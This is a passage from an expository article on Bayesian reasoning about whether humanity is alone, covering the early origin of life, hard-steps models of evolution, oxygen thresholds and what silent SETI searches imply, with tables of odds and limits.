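| Log-uniform on the rate, from 0.001 | 50% | 9% |
| Uniform on the average waiting time, up to 1,000 billion years | 99.9% | 99.4% |

With either uniform prior, the choice of prior determines the conclusion, whatever the geological evidence. Spiegel and Turner prefer the log-uniform prior, which lets the evidence affect the conclusion, but the result depends on the prior's lower limit. The 9% becomes 24% if the limit is 10⁻¹¹, roughly one origin per galaxy, and 38% if it is 10⁻²², roughly one per observable universe.

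In 2002, Lineweaver and Davis concluded with 95% confidence, from life's early start on Earth, that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Spiegel and Turner traced that confidence to a uniform prior implicit in the calculation. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), Brewer had also found that the early start is some evidence that life is common but does not rule out that it arose only once in the history of the universe.

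The factor of 15 also depends on the dates. If intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, life had to start within 0.9 billion years of the planet becoming habitable. If the first firm evidence of life dates from 0.8 billion years after the planet became habitable, the factor is only 1.1, because life would have started that early on almost every planet with observers, whether or not it starts easily.

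### Kipping's odds for a fast start

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long intelligence takes to evolve. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that rate as a second unknown and estimated both together. He then compared a fast origin of life with a slow one and found a minimum Bayes factor that holds however quickly intelligence evolves. If T is the length of time for which Earth can support intelligent life and t is the time by which life had appeared, the minimum for an early start is

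Bayes factor = T / 2t

The formula follows from assuming that intelligence evolves slowly, which is the case that gives the minimum. Kipping sets T, the length of the habitable period, at 5.3 billion years, from the first oceans 4.4 billion years ago to the expected end of plant life in 0.9 billion. Some disputed chemical traces suggest that life began within 0.3 billion years of the oceans. If the origin of life is slow too, it could have happened at any time in the 4.4 billion years before us, with about a 7% chance of happening in the first 0.3 billion. A fast origin makes an early start practically certain, so the early start alone favors a fast origin by about 14.5 to 1. But we arrived late, 83% of the way through the habitable period, and intelligence tends to arrive later if life also starts slowly. Our late arrival therefore favors a slow origin by about 1.7 to 1, which lowers the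 overall odds for a fast origin to 8.7 to 1.

The result then depends on the age of the earliest life. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) repeated the calculation with a new estimate of that age from genetics.

| Evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
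| Stromatolites (layered microbial structures) in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal with an isotope ratio typical of life | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the organism or population from which all known life descends. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it lived 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago (95% range). The estimate is based on genes that duplicated before LUCA lived and on how far the copies have diverged since, with fossils and isotope records used to work out the rate.

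Odds of 13 to 1 pass the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence, and raise a 50% probability to 93%. Kipping found that the odds stay at 10 or above however much longer the biosphere lasts, even if an unknown civilization lived on Earth during the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and traveled here, they are 9 to 1 or slightly more. The date of LUCA matters more, with the formula giving 8.4 to 1 at the young end of the 95% range and about 36 to 1 at the old end. Kipping acknowledges that the genetic date is a recent estimate and may not survive scrutiny.

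The formula also assumes that life could have begun at any time while Earth was habitable. Spiegel and Turner point out that the opportunity may have been much shorter if life needs conditions found only on a young planet. If the right chemistry lasted only 300 million years, even a very improbable origin had to fall within that time. Finding that life had begun by 200 million years would then favor a fast origin by only about 1.5 to 1. Kipping's checks vary when the biosphere ends, but not when the opportunity for a first cell ended.

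*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that an early start could also result from competition between an unlikely step and a faster one that leads to a dead end. For example, a simpler genetic code may have been easier to reach but unable to support complex organisms. If such a code usually took over a planet within 100 million years, then on the rare planets where a better code arose first, it would have done so within about 100 million years on average. Observers would live only on those planets, so they would find an early start however unlikely the better code was.

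In the most recent analysis, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) accept the calculations but interpret them more cautiously. They show that the formulas in the earlier papers are compatible and differ only in which facts they treat as already known. They add a weak term for the existence of any observers at all, which excludes only rates so low that no observers would be expected anywhere. They conclude that the early start does not rule out pessimistic values. This is consistent with odds of 13 to 1, because a factor of 13 is small next to the dozens of orders of magnitude that some priors give to a slow origin.

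### What a fast origin of life would change

The 2018 model assumes a wide distribution for the number of times life originates per planet, with half of it below one. Reducing the weight of that half by Kipping's factor of 13 lowers the probability that N is below 1 from 52% to about 16%, and the equivalent probability for the observable universe from 38% to about 5%. If that factor is right, the model gives much less reason to think we are alone.

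However, Kipping says the result concerns planets like Earth, which may be incredibly rare. He analyzes what would happen if Earth's history started again, and doesn't estimate how many other planets had similar oceans, chemistry and stability for billions of years.

The early date also gives no direct information about any step after the first cells. If the model gave intelligence the same wide range of uncertainty as the origin of life, instead of three orders of magnitude, the probability that N is below 1 would be about 46% even if every suitable planet had life.

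Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history started over. Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve here, which rules out a typical time of far less than a billion years. But this timing gives little evidence on whether the typical time is a few billion years or much longer.

### Why improbable steps look evenly spaced

The second part of Carter's selection argument concerns the late arrival of intelligence. As in Whitmire's argument, there is no obvious reason for a biological timescale to match a planet's habitable lifetime, yet observers appeared on Earth after a large fraction of that lifetime had passed. Carter argued that evolution usually needs far more time to produce observers than a star provides, so on the few planets where observers do appear, they are likely to appear late.

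Later authors developed this into the hard-steps model. A hard step is a necessary event whose expected waiting time is much longer than the habitable period T. Suppose that n such steps must happen in order, and that step i has a small constant rate rᵢ. The probability density for waiting times t₁, t₂ and so on is the product of the terms

rᵢ e^(−rᵢtᵢ)

Because rᵢT is much smaller than 1, each exponential is practically 1 throughout the habitable period. The density is therefore almost the same for every set of waiting times that fits. On the planets where all n steps succeed, they divide T into n + 1 intervals, counting the time left over at the end, and no interval is favored over any other. Each must therefore have the same average length:

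average interval = T / (n + 1)

The fossil record of a planet that completes several very unlikely steps would not show how unlikely they were. If there are three steps, each with an expected wait of 50 billion years, and planets stay habitable for 5.3 billion years, about one planet in 5,000 completes all three. If each expected wait is 5,000 billion years instead, about one in 5 billion does. In both cases, the steps on the successful planets come about 1.3 billion years apart on average, and about 1.3 billion years remain after the last one.

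The time Earth has left as a habitable planet gives an estimate of n, the number of steps. With 0.9 billion years left out of 5.3 billion, n + 1 is about 5.9, which suggests five steps. A newer estimate of 1.8 billion years left for the biosphere suggests two or three. In 1983, Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years, and proposed only one or two. The estimate of n would be imprecise even if the remaining time were known, because it applies an average to a single planet. Published work has found that a 95% confidence interval can include as many as 12 steps.

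Five popular candidates for the hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants), animals, and Homo sapiens. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, calculate that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years. That is close to the 0.88 billion that the formula gives for five steps, but the agreement is weak evidence, because any series of five events that began soon after the oceans formed and ended today would have a similar average gap. The model also predicts a standard deviation of about 0.75 billion years for each gap. The actual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, so they are, if anything, more regular than chance would usually make them.

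Researchers also disagree about which steps belong on the list. Mills and colleagues compared eight proposals, which originally listed between 2 and 10 steps. Only the origin of life and the arrival of humans were in all eight. Carter's candidates were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in brain development, and *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

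### From the dates to "intelligent life is rare"

Most earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the number of steps and used their dates to estimate how hard each one was. Sandberg and Drexler co-wrote both this paper and "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", so the papers' conclusions are not independent.

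The model includes up to four steps: life by 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes by 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction by 1.2 billion, and intelligence today. The prior on each step's expected waiting time is log-uniform, from a few minutes (about as fast as bacteria can divide) to 10¹⁹ years. The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one in a trillion chance of completing the steps in time. If the chance is lower than that, the galaxy probably has no other intelligent species that took a similar route.

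| Steps included | Before the dates | After the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 66% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 51% | 5.9% |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 39% | 1.4% |

Much of the change in these results comes from excluding waiting times that no biologist would have defended, so they are weaker evidence that we are alone than they appear. More than half of each prior covers waits shorter than a billion years, including typical waits of only a few hours for complex cells to evolve. The fossil record rules that out. The remaining range is mostly the ten orders of magnitude from a billion years to the prior's upper limit, and the dates barely help distinguish among waiting times in that range.

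Simple arithmetic can reproduce most of the pessimism. If a step's expected wait is equally likely to fall in any of ten orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in the shortest, between 1 and 10 billion years, is one in ten. For three independent steps, the chance that all three do is one in 1,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a similar probability, 0.2% or one in 500, that a planet has a better than 1% chance of completing the three steps.

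The upper limit therefore matters a great deal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, in the three-step model, it would have to fall to about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that Earth's chance of success was above one in ten. They consider a limit that low unrealistic, for much the same reasons that the 2018 paper gave for allowing a tiny fl. Those reasons justify allowing very long waits, but they don't justify giving each order of magnitude the same weight.

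Uncertainty about the dates also weakens the result. In a two-step model with only the origins of life and eukaryotes, there is a 4% probability that the chance of success exceeds 1% if life took 0.4 billion years to appear. That probability rises to 16% if life could have taken anywhere from 0 to 0.9 billion years, which describes the evidence better. The paper also notes that the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses with more observers, would reverse its conclusion by ruling out extremely slow rates.

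### Steps that had to wait for oxygen

One premise of the hard-steps argument is that intelligence could, with enough luck, have appeared at any time after life did. Mills and colleagues reply that this was impossible for most of Earth's history. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, humans need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so humans could have breathed it for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's oxygen.

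Earlier steps may have had their own oxygen thresholds. Eukaryotes probably needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has had that much for about 2.2 billion years. Animals needed more, perhaps 0.1% to 1%, although geologists disagree about when the atmosphere reached that level and whether a lack of oxygen delayed animals. In this account, evolution took billions of years because Earth's environment changed slowly, and each innovation followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed it.

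Humans appeared 83% of the way through Earth's habitable period if it is measured from the first oceans, but 31% of the way through if it is measured from the rise of oxygen 400 million years ago, with 0.9 billion years still to come. On the second measure humans did not arrive late, so their timing no longer suggests that intelligence is improbable. It does not show that intelligence evolves easily either, because a very improbable event could happen at that point as well as at any other.

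Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of this idea by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until 0.8 billion years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. This shifted the results toward faster rates, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than one chance in a trillion. The test kept the same prior, with its upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, so it mostly confirms that the dates cannot exclude long waits.

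If a planet typically takes four billion years to build up enough oxygen, the oxygen account still doesn't explain why that is close to the time its star allows. Mills and colleagues accept that other planets might do it much faster, much more slowly or never. If most never do, the improbable step is geological, and we could be just as alone. They argue that oxygen was only a matter of time once photosynthesis had evolved, but this rests on models of a single planet. They say they have not falsified the hard-steps model and offer theirs as a testable alternative.

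### Events that happened only once

When an evolutionary step happened only once, biologists often infer that it was improbable. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but all eukaryotes descend from a single ancestor, and all animals from a single later one. Organisms that make oxygen by photosynthesis also descend from a single ancestor, except for those that acquired the ability by absorbing organisms that already had it.

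Mills and colleagues give two reasons why an easy step could leave the same pattern. One is that other lineages also took the step but died out, a possibility Gribbin allowed for with complex cells. The paleontologist Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, as expected if evidence is lost over time. He also found that groups that recently evolved a repeated innovation are often tiny. Half to three-quarters of those in the fossil record have five species or fewer.

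The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily such a group could vanish. The ancestors of plants and most algae gained the ability to photosynthesize by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But *Paulinella* did much the same with a different bacterium about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, paleontologists would almost certainly never have recognized a second case.

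The other reason is that the first success can prevent a second. Established organisms may eat newcomers or outcompete them before they have had time to improve. They may also change the environment, as early photosynthetic organisms did when they filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Something similar may have happened with intelligence, since modern humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers still debate this.

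An evolutionary step that appears unique may have been hard, but an easy step can also leave only one surviving lineage. If easy steps do so half the time, one unique step favors the "hard" explanation by only 2 to 1. Five independent cases would favor it by 32 to 1, but the usual candidates are not a fair sample. John Barrow and Frank Tipler included only unique steps in their influential 1986 list, and such lists leave out multicellularity in general because it evolved many times. Counting the uniqueness of these steps as evidence that evolution is hard is circular, because they were chosen for being unique.

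### Observations that would separate the two views

Finding that a step toward intelligent life happened twice independently would be much stronger evidence against a long expected wait than finding that it happened slightly earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than 1,000 billion years for eukaryotes to evolve. A second, unrelated origin of eukaryotes would rule it out, because the likelihood of a repeat falls toward zero as the expected wait grows. For the origin of life, they estimate that evidence of life within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would also rule out such a long wait.

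Geologists could test the hard-steps model by comparing the date of each innovation with the date when the environment first allowed it. If every innovation appeared soon after it became possible, chance would explain little of the timing. Long delays would favor hard steps, unless some other missing condition accounted for them. For most candidate steps, both dates are still too uncertain for this comparison. Laboratory work could also test the model, which predicts that events such as the origin of the genetic code and the first complex cell required extraordinary luck. Finding an easy chemical or biological route to one of them would count against the model.

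Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also infer from the model that M dwarfs must be hostile to complex life. These stars can shine for a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, the extra time would make hard steps there between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ times as likely, and we should be surprised to orbit a star like the sun. But the universe is only 13.8 billion years old, so nearly all of that extra time lies in the future. Brewer and colleagues point out that most life around M dwarfs could arise then. Finding that these stars are hostile would therefore support hard steps less than it first appears.

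The most direct test is to study the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets of different ages. Mills and colleagues describe what each possibility predicts.

| If this is true | Expected on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Gases produced by life are rare |
| Life is easy, but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard | Signs of life without oxygen are common, and oxygen-rich atmospheres are rare |
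| There are no hard steps | Both kinds are common, with more oxygen on older planets |

The share of planets that have reached each stage matters more than the trend with age, because hard steps also become more likely as a planet gets older, even though only a tiny fraction of planets would ever complete them. Even a survey that found many oxygen-rich planets would not test the steps from complex cells to intelligence, because microbes alone could produce the oxygen. Testing those steps would require looking for signs of technology, which Mills and colleagues expect to be common on old enough planets if no step is hard.

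## How to calculate what an unsuccessful search shows

Astronomers have listened for artificial signals since 1960 and have found none. By Bayes' rule, this is evidence that there is nothing to find, but only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if there had been something.

### The detection probability

Let c be the detection probability, which is the chance that a search would have found another civilization if the galaxy has any. If humanity is alone, the search is certain to find nothing, assuming it raises no false alarms. If there are others, it finds nothing with probability 1 − c. The Bayes factor in favor of being alone is therefore

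1 / (1 − c)

Someone who starts from even odds ends up with odds of 1 to (1 − c), which is a probability of

1 / (2 − c)

Let c be the probability that a search would detect another intelligent species if one existed. If we start with a 50% credence that we are alone, an unsuccessful search raises it to 50.3% when c is 1%, 67% when c is 50%, and 99% when c is 99%. For the search to provide strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 10), c must be 90%. The cost and length of a search matter only if they change c, which was practically zero for Shostak's walk in search of hippos.

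A weak search can still be worth making. If the odds that we are alone are even and c is 1%, the search has one chance in 200 of a discovery, which would reduce the credence that we are alone from 50% to zero. In the other 199 cases, that credence rises by a quarter of a percentage point. Weighted by their probabilities, the fall and the rise balance exactly. Anyone who confidently expects a search to fail, whether or not others exist, therefore cannot treat its failure as strong evidence that we are alone.

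Evidence from weak searches can add up. If another civilization exists and 100 independent searches each have a 1% chance of detecting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If all of them fail, a 50% probability that humanity is alone rises to 73%. This calculation only works if the searches are independent. If other civilizations communicate in a way that none of the 100 searches could pick up, the failures after the first add no evidence.

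The detection probability also depends on how many civilizations there are to find. Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, gives the chance of at least one detection among N civilizations, each with the same chance P of being noticed, as

1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

If P is one in a million, the chance of finding at least one civilization is one in a million if there is only one other, about 1% if there are 10,000, and 63% if there are a million. "There are others" covers all of these cases, so c is the average of these chances, weighted by how probable each number of civilizations seemed before the search. Two people who agree on everything about a telescope can still disagree about c if one expects millions of civilizations and the other expects a handful.

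### The rule of three

Astronomers often avoid this difficulty by reporting a limit instead of a probability. Suppose that a share f of stars has a transmitter that the search would detect. Among n stars, the expected number of transmitters is fn, and the chance of finding none is e⁻ᶠⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so the limit is

f = 3 / n

*Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (Mason, Garrett and Siemion, 2025) derives the "rule of three" for radio searches. If more than 3/n of all stars had a transmitter the search could detect, a search of n stars would have a more than 95% chance of finding at least one.

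A search of 1,000 stars that finds nothing therefore limits the share to 0.3%. A galaxy of 100 billion stars could still have up to 300 million transmitters. To rule out even a single transmitter with 95% confidence, astronomers would have to check 95% of the galaxy's stars.

Mason and her coauthors applied the rule to 1,229 observations by Breakthrough Listen, a large search program. A radio telescope aimed at one star also picks up signals from stars behind it, so they used a model of the Milky Way to estimate that about 301,000 stars within 2.5 kiloparsecs (8,000 light-years) had been in view. This gives an upper limit of about one transmitter per 100,000 stars, or a million in the galaxy.

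The limit of one in 100,000 applies only to transmitters with an equivalent isotropic radiated power (EIRP) above 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. EIRP is the power a transmitter would need to appear as strong to us if it sent equally in all directions. This threshold is about 5,000 times the EIRP of the planetary radar at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico. For transmitters only ten times as strong as Arecibo's, about 2,600 cataloged stars were close enough for the search to detect a signal. The limit is then 0.12%, so about 115 million stars in the galaxy could have such transmitters.

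The limit also assumes that the transmitter is always on. If the search would detect only a share d of the transmitters it points at, the limit becomes 3/(nd). For example, if each transmitter is on for a random 1% of the time and a survey briefly observes 1,000 stars, the limit is 30% instead of 0.3%. A signal can also fade into the noise because its planet's motion makes its frequency drift. In an example from Mason and colleagues, this raises the power needed for detection sixfold.

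Finally, the sampled stars must be representative of those to which the limit is applied. The simulated sample within one kiloparsec includes about 32,000 M dwarfs, which give a limit of 0.009%, but only 1,768 sunlike stars, which give a limit of 0.17%. If civilizations arise only around sunlike stars, the M dwarfs are irrelevant and the 0.17% limit applies.

### How seven stars gave a limit of 6%

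The rule of three does not give the probability that the true share lies below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and when the sample is small, the result can depend mostly on the prior.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-hosting Systems*, used the Five-hundred-meter Aperture Spherical Telescope (FAST) in China, the world's largest single-dish radio telescope, to observe seven nearby stars. They found no signal and concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 5.98% of such stars have a transmitter they could have detected. Without a prior, the limit from seven stars is about 35%. (The rule of three gives 43%, but it is a poor approximation for so few stars.)

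The difference comes from a log-uniform prior on the share of stars with a transmitter. Li and his coauthors also gave the detection probability a uniform prior from 0 to 1, which weakens the limit because it allows for the possibility that the search would have missed most signals. If they had also used a uniform prior for the share, the same observations would have given a limit of 87%.

The limit also depends on the lower cutoff of the log-uniform prior. Li and colleagues say that they used a small positive number but do not give it. A cutoff of 10⁻¹² in their formula reproduces their result. The table shows the results for other cutoffs.

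| Lower cutoff on the share of stars | 95% limit from the prior alone | 95% limit after seven silent stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 71% | 32% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50% | 16% |
| 10⁻¹² | 25% | 6% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10% | 2% |

With the cutoff that matches the published figure, the limit was already 25% before any observations. With a cutoff of 10⁻²⁰, the prior alone would have given a tighter limit than seven observations give without a prior. The 5.98% limit therefore depends too much on the cutoff to be quoted as a measurement.

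Adding 33 stars from an earlier FAST search lowered the published limit to 1.41%, which the same cutoff also reproduces. Without a prior, the limit from the 40 stars is 7.2%, still about five times the published one, because the log-uniform prior gives more weight to small shares until a survey finds something.

The stated power also needs correcting. Li and his coauthors give the limit for transmitters with an EIRP above 4 × 10⁸ watts, but that threshold applies only to Barnard's Star, the nearest of the seven. The power needed for detection grows with the square of the distance. Upsilon Andromedae is more than seven times as far away, so a transmitter there would have to be about 54 times as powerful. A limit that uses all seven stars therefore holds only above about 2 × 10¹⁰ watts.

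### What radio silence does to the 2018 model

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord started from a 52% probability that N is below 1 and worked out how several kinds of silence would change it. Each run of their model has its own N, and they multiplied the run's weight by the probability of silence in a galaxy with that N. For a survey of K stars in a galaxy of 300 billion, this is

(1 − N / 300 billion)ᴷ

If a survey covers 1,000 stars (K = 1,000) and finds nothing, a run with a million civilizations keeps 99.7% of its weight, and a run with 300 million keeps 37%. Very few runs have an N that large, so the probability of being alone rises only from 52% to 53%. Even if N was at least 1, the survey had only a 3% or 4% chance of finding a civilization. The mean of N falls much further, from 27 million to 2.5 million, because it depended on the few runs with enormous values.

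They also considered the possibility that no civilization exists within 18 parsecs (about 59 light-years), which would raise the 52% to 57%. They cite estimates that today's typical human transmissions could be detected from that far away.

The formula in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* for this second case appears to contain a mistake. If V is the volume of the galaxy and d is the distance, the expected number of civilizations in range is 4πNd³/(3V), and the probability that there are none is e^(−4πNd³/(3V)). The paper instead gives 1 minus this quantity, which is the probability that there is at least one. Used as printed, the formula would make finding no civilizations in range evidence for a larger N. In the published results the median N falls from 0.32 to 0.0048, so the mistake is probably only in the printing.

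Even so, 57% looks too high. There are about 0.14 stars per cubic parsec near the sun, so about 3,400 lie within 18 parsecs. Treating these like the 1,000 stars in the other calculation raises the 52% only to about 54%. To reach 57%, the same volume would have to contain roughly 30 times as large a share of the galaxy's stars. The discrepancy has little effect on the conclusion because both figures are close to the starting point.

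The median of fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, falls much more sharply, from 0.64 to 0.09 after 1,000 silent stars and to about three in a million after silence within 18 parsecs. The probability distribution for fl is so wide that one percentage point of probability near its center covers more than an order of magnitude, so a tiny shift in belief moves the median a long way. The sevenfold drop after 1,000 silent stars therefore does not show that life is seven times rarer than it seemed.

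An unsuccessful search lowers the median estimate of L, the lifetime of civilizations, by about half at most. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that silence mainly suggests that life is rare, and is only weak evidence about whether civilizations soon die out. They reach this conclusion because they allowed a much wider range of low values for fl, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. They acknowledge that the conclusion can change if the uncertainty about the steps in our past covers less than seven orders of magnitude.

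### Sixty-five years of listening

Humanity could also have noticed a signal without surveying selected stars. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) estimate the chance that some civilization would have made itself known during the roughly 65 years that radio telescopes have been able to pick up a signal.

The model covers the roughly two million stars within 500 light-years, of which between 10% and 60% have a habitable planet. Each planet moves at random between four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age") and can fall back as well as advance. A civilization in its Space Age transmits continuously in all directions, and Earth can detect it from anywhere within the 500 light-years. Contact requires a signal to arrive during our 65 years, so a civilization 300 light-years away, for instance, must have been transmitting at some point between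 365 and 300 years ago.

Spahn and Teufl drew 100,000 random combinations of stage lengths and setback rates for each share of habitable planets. The table gives an upper bound on the median chance of contact. In the "Earth-like" rows, planets take 4.1 to 6.5 billion years on average to reach a Space Age, which then lasts between 100 and 10,000 years.

| Timeline | Stars with a habitable planet | Median chance of contact |
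|---|---|---|
| Any | 10% | under 7% |
| Any | 60% | under 42% |
| Earth-like | 10% | under 1% |
| Earth-like | 60% | under 6% |

If planets follow Earth's timeline, we should expect a search to find nothing whether or not other intelligent species exist in the galaxy. The highest median detection probability for Earth-like timelines is 5.4%. At that value, an unsuccessful search gives a Bayes factor of 1.06 in favor of our being alone, which raises the probability from 50% to 51.4%.

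Many civilizations could go unnoticed. In one scenario, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average, and the chance of contact is 23%. If the other stars in a galaxy of 100 billion are like those nearby, about 12,000 civilizations would be transmitting at any time. Even so, there would be a 77% chance that we would have heard nothing.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. In the same scenario, the chance of contact is 0.2% if signals can be detected from 100 light-years, and it would be about 87% for 1,000 light-years at the same density of stars. Spahn and Teufl consider a range of 500 light-years generous, since they think ordinary radio leakage like ours would be detectable from less than 10 light-years, far below the 59 used in the 2018 paper. Contact becomes close to certain if the risk of setbacks after intelligence appears is 1% rather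 than 10%, because a planet that lost its Space Age would then almost always regain it.

A median can also understate the detection probability, because Bayes' rule uses the average. If three equally probable scenarios give a 1%, 3% and 98% chance of contact, the median is 3% but the average is 34%. Spahn and Teufl find that the chance is near zero or near one in most of their scenarios. Silence is therefore good evidence against the scenarios where contact was almost certain, even though it was unsurprising in the typical Earth-like case.

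Civiletti's model leads to the opposite expectation. It assumes that Earth can detect signals of any strength from anywhere in the galaxy. If one new civilization appears each year and transmits for about 630 years, the model gives a more than 99% chance of detecting at least one. Its assumptions imply an even higher chance, because about 630 signals would be reaching Earth at any time. A signal from 1,000 light-years away reaches us today if its sender was transmitting 1,000 years ago, and on average there were as many senders then as now. Civiletti gets about five signals because the calculation leaves out most of the civilizations that have stopped transmitting but whose signals are still crossing the galaxy.

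If we could detect every signal that reached us, silence would be strong evidence, and the rule of three would limit N to about 3. Civiletti calls the model a toy and lists its neglect of signal strength among its significant limitations. Most of the disagreement with Spahn and Teufl is about range, since only about 0.002% of the galaxy's stars are within 500 light-years.

### False alarms and discarded signals

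The formula for c assumed that a search of an empty galaxy finds nothing, but real searches flag many events that astronomers must then assess. In one of FAST's two polarization channels, the software flagged 11,537 events while the telescope was pointing at the seven stars, and Li and his coauthors attributed all of them to human interference or noise. In a separate search for repeating pulses, they discarded every candidate in more than a third of the frequency band because interference there was so severe. They would have discarded a real pulse at those frequencies too. The detection probability must therefore include the chance that astronomers would have accepted the signal as real, and stricter standards for acceptance make a null result weaker evidence.

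Looser standards would make a claimed detection less convincing. Kipping's 2026 analysis, which covers signs of both life and technology, considers a survey with a perfect detector in which some natural process, called a confounder, can imitate the sign. If nothing could imitate the sign, one detection would be conclusive. If a confounder is known to produce the sign on half of all planets, strong evidence for life requires at least five planets, all with the sign. If it is known to do so on 99% of planets, the minimum rises to 359.

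Strong evidence for life is far harder to get when nobody knows the rate of confounders, the nonliving processes that produce the same sign. With uniform priors on both that rate and the share of planets with life, it takes 12,366 planets, all showing the sign. With other standard priors it takes more than 40 trillion. If all 25 planets in a survey by the Habitable Worlds Observatory showed the sign, the Bayes factor in favor of life would be only 3.9 with the uniform priors, because a confounder present on every planet would explain the result as well as life would.

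Even if chemists know enough to rule out a confounder that works on every planet, Kipping argues that the number of positive planets a survey needs depends too much on the upper limit they set for the confounder rate. The survey needs 461 if the limit is 99.9% and 2,165 if it is 99.99%, and it is hard to see how anybody could justify one limit over the other. Kipping proposes comparing two groups of planets that differ in how often they have life but share the same rate of confounders. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible results would be strong evidence for life. It is difficult to find a difference between the groups that affects life without also affecting the chemistry that imitates it.

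The problem may be smaller for signs of technology. Kipping accepts that a laser flashing the first 100 digits of pi would be hard to explain naturally. A plain narrowband radio signal would be weaker evidence of technology, since a 2024 proposal attributes the "Wow!" signal, an unexplained radio burst from 1977, to a cloud of cold hydrogen.

### Why "not common" does not mean "alone"

In Kipping's analysis, it is much easier to get strong evidence that life is absent than that it is present. A third prior, which makes every possible number of positive results equally likely, raises the earlier figures of 9 and 32 planets without the sign only to 99. Confounders don't affect these figures, because there are no positive results for them to explain.

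The numbers are small because of the rival hypothesis that "absence" is compared with. With the uniform prior, the rival is that the share of planets with the sign is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. On average it predicts that half the planets will have the sign, so a short run of failures counts heavily against it. The same survey would barely count against a rival that predicts a small share. The table shows how the strength of the evidence depends on the rival, assuming a flawless search.

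| Rival to "no planet has the sign" | Bayes factor for absence after 1,000 failures | Failures needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Any share from 0% to 100%, equally likely | 1,001 | 9 |
| 1% of planets | about 23,000 | 230 |
| One planet in a million | 1.001 | 2.3 million |
| One planet in 10 billion | 1.0000001 | 23 billion |

In a galaxy of 100 billion stars with one suitable planet per star, the last rival hypothesis still implies ten inhabited planets. Kipping's hypothesis of absence also covers only the surveyed planets, so strong evidence that none of 25 planets has life is compatible with life on millions of others.

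The same reasoning can turn apparent detections into evidence of absence. Kipping discusses a search for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star to collect its energy. About 11,000 of 320,000 infrared sources matched the models. With uniform priors, his formula gives a Bayes factor of about 29 in favor of all 11,000 being false positives, because under the rival hypothesis far more than 3% of sources should have matched. This is a reason to doubt that Dyson spheres are common, but hardly a reason to doubt that a few exist.

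The next table uses the earlier priors on f, the fraction of stars with a civilization, to show how a search bears on whether we are alone. It gives the probability that f is below 10⁻¹¹, which would mean less than one expected civilization in the galaxy, before and after a flawless search that finds nothing.

| Prior on f | Before | After 1,000 stars | After a million stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
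| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹² to 1 | 8% | 11% | 17% |
| Log-uniform, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 89% | 92% | 95% |

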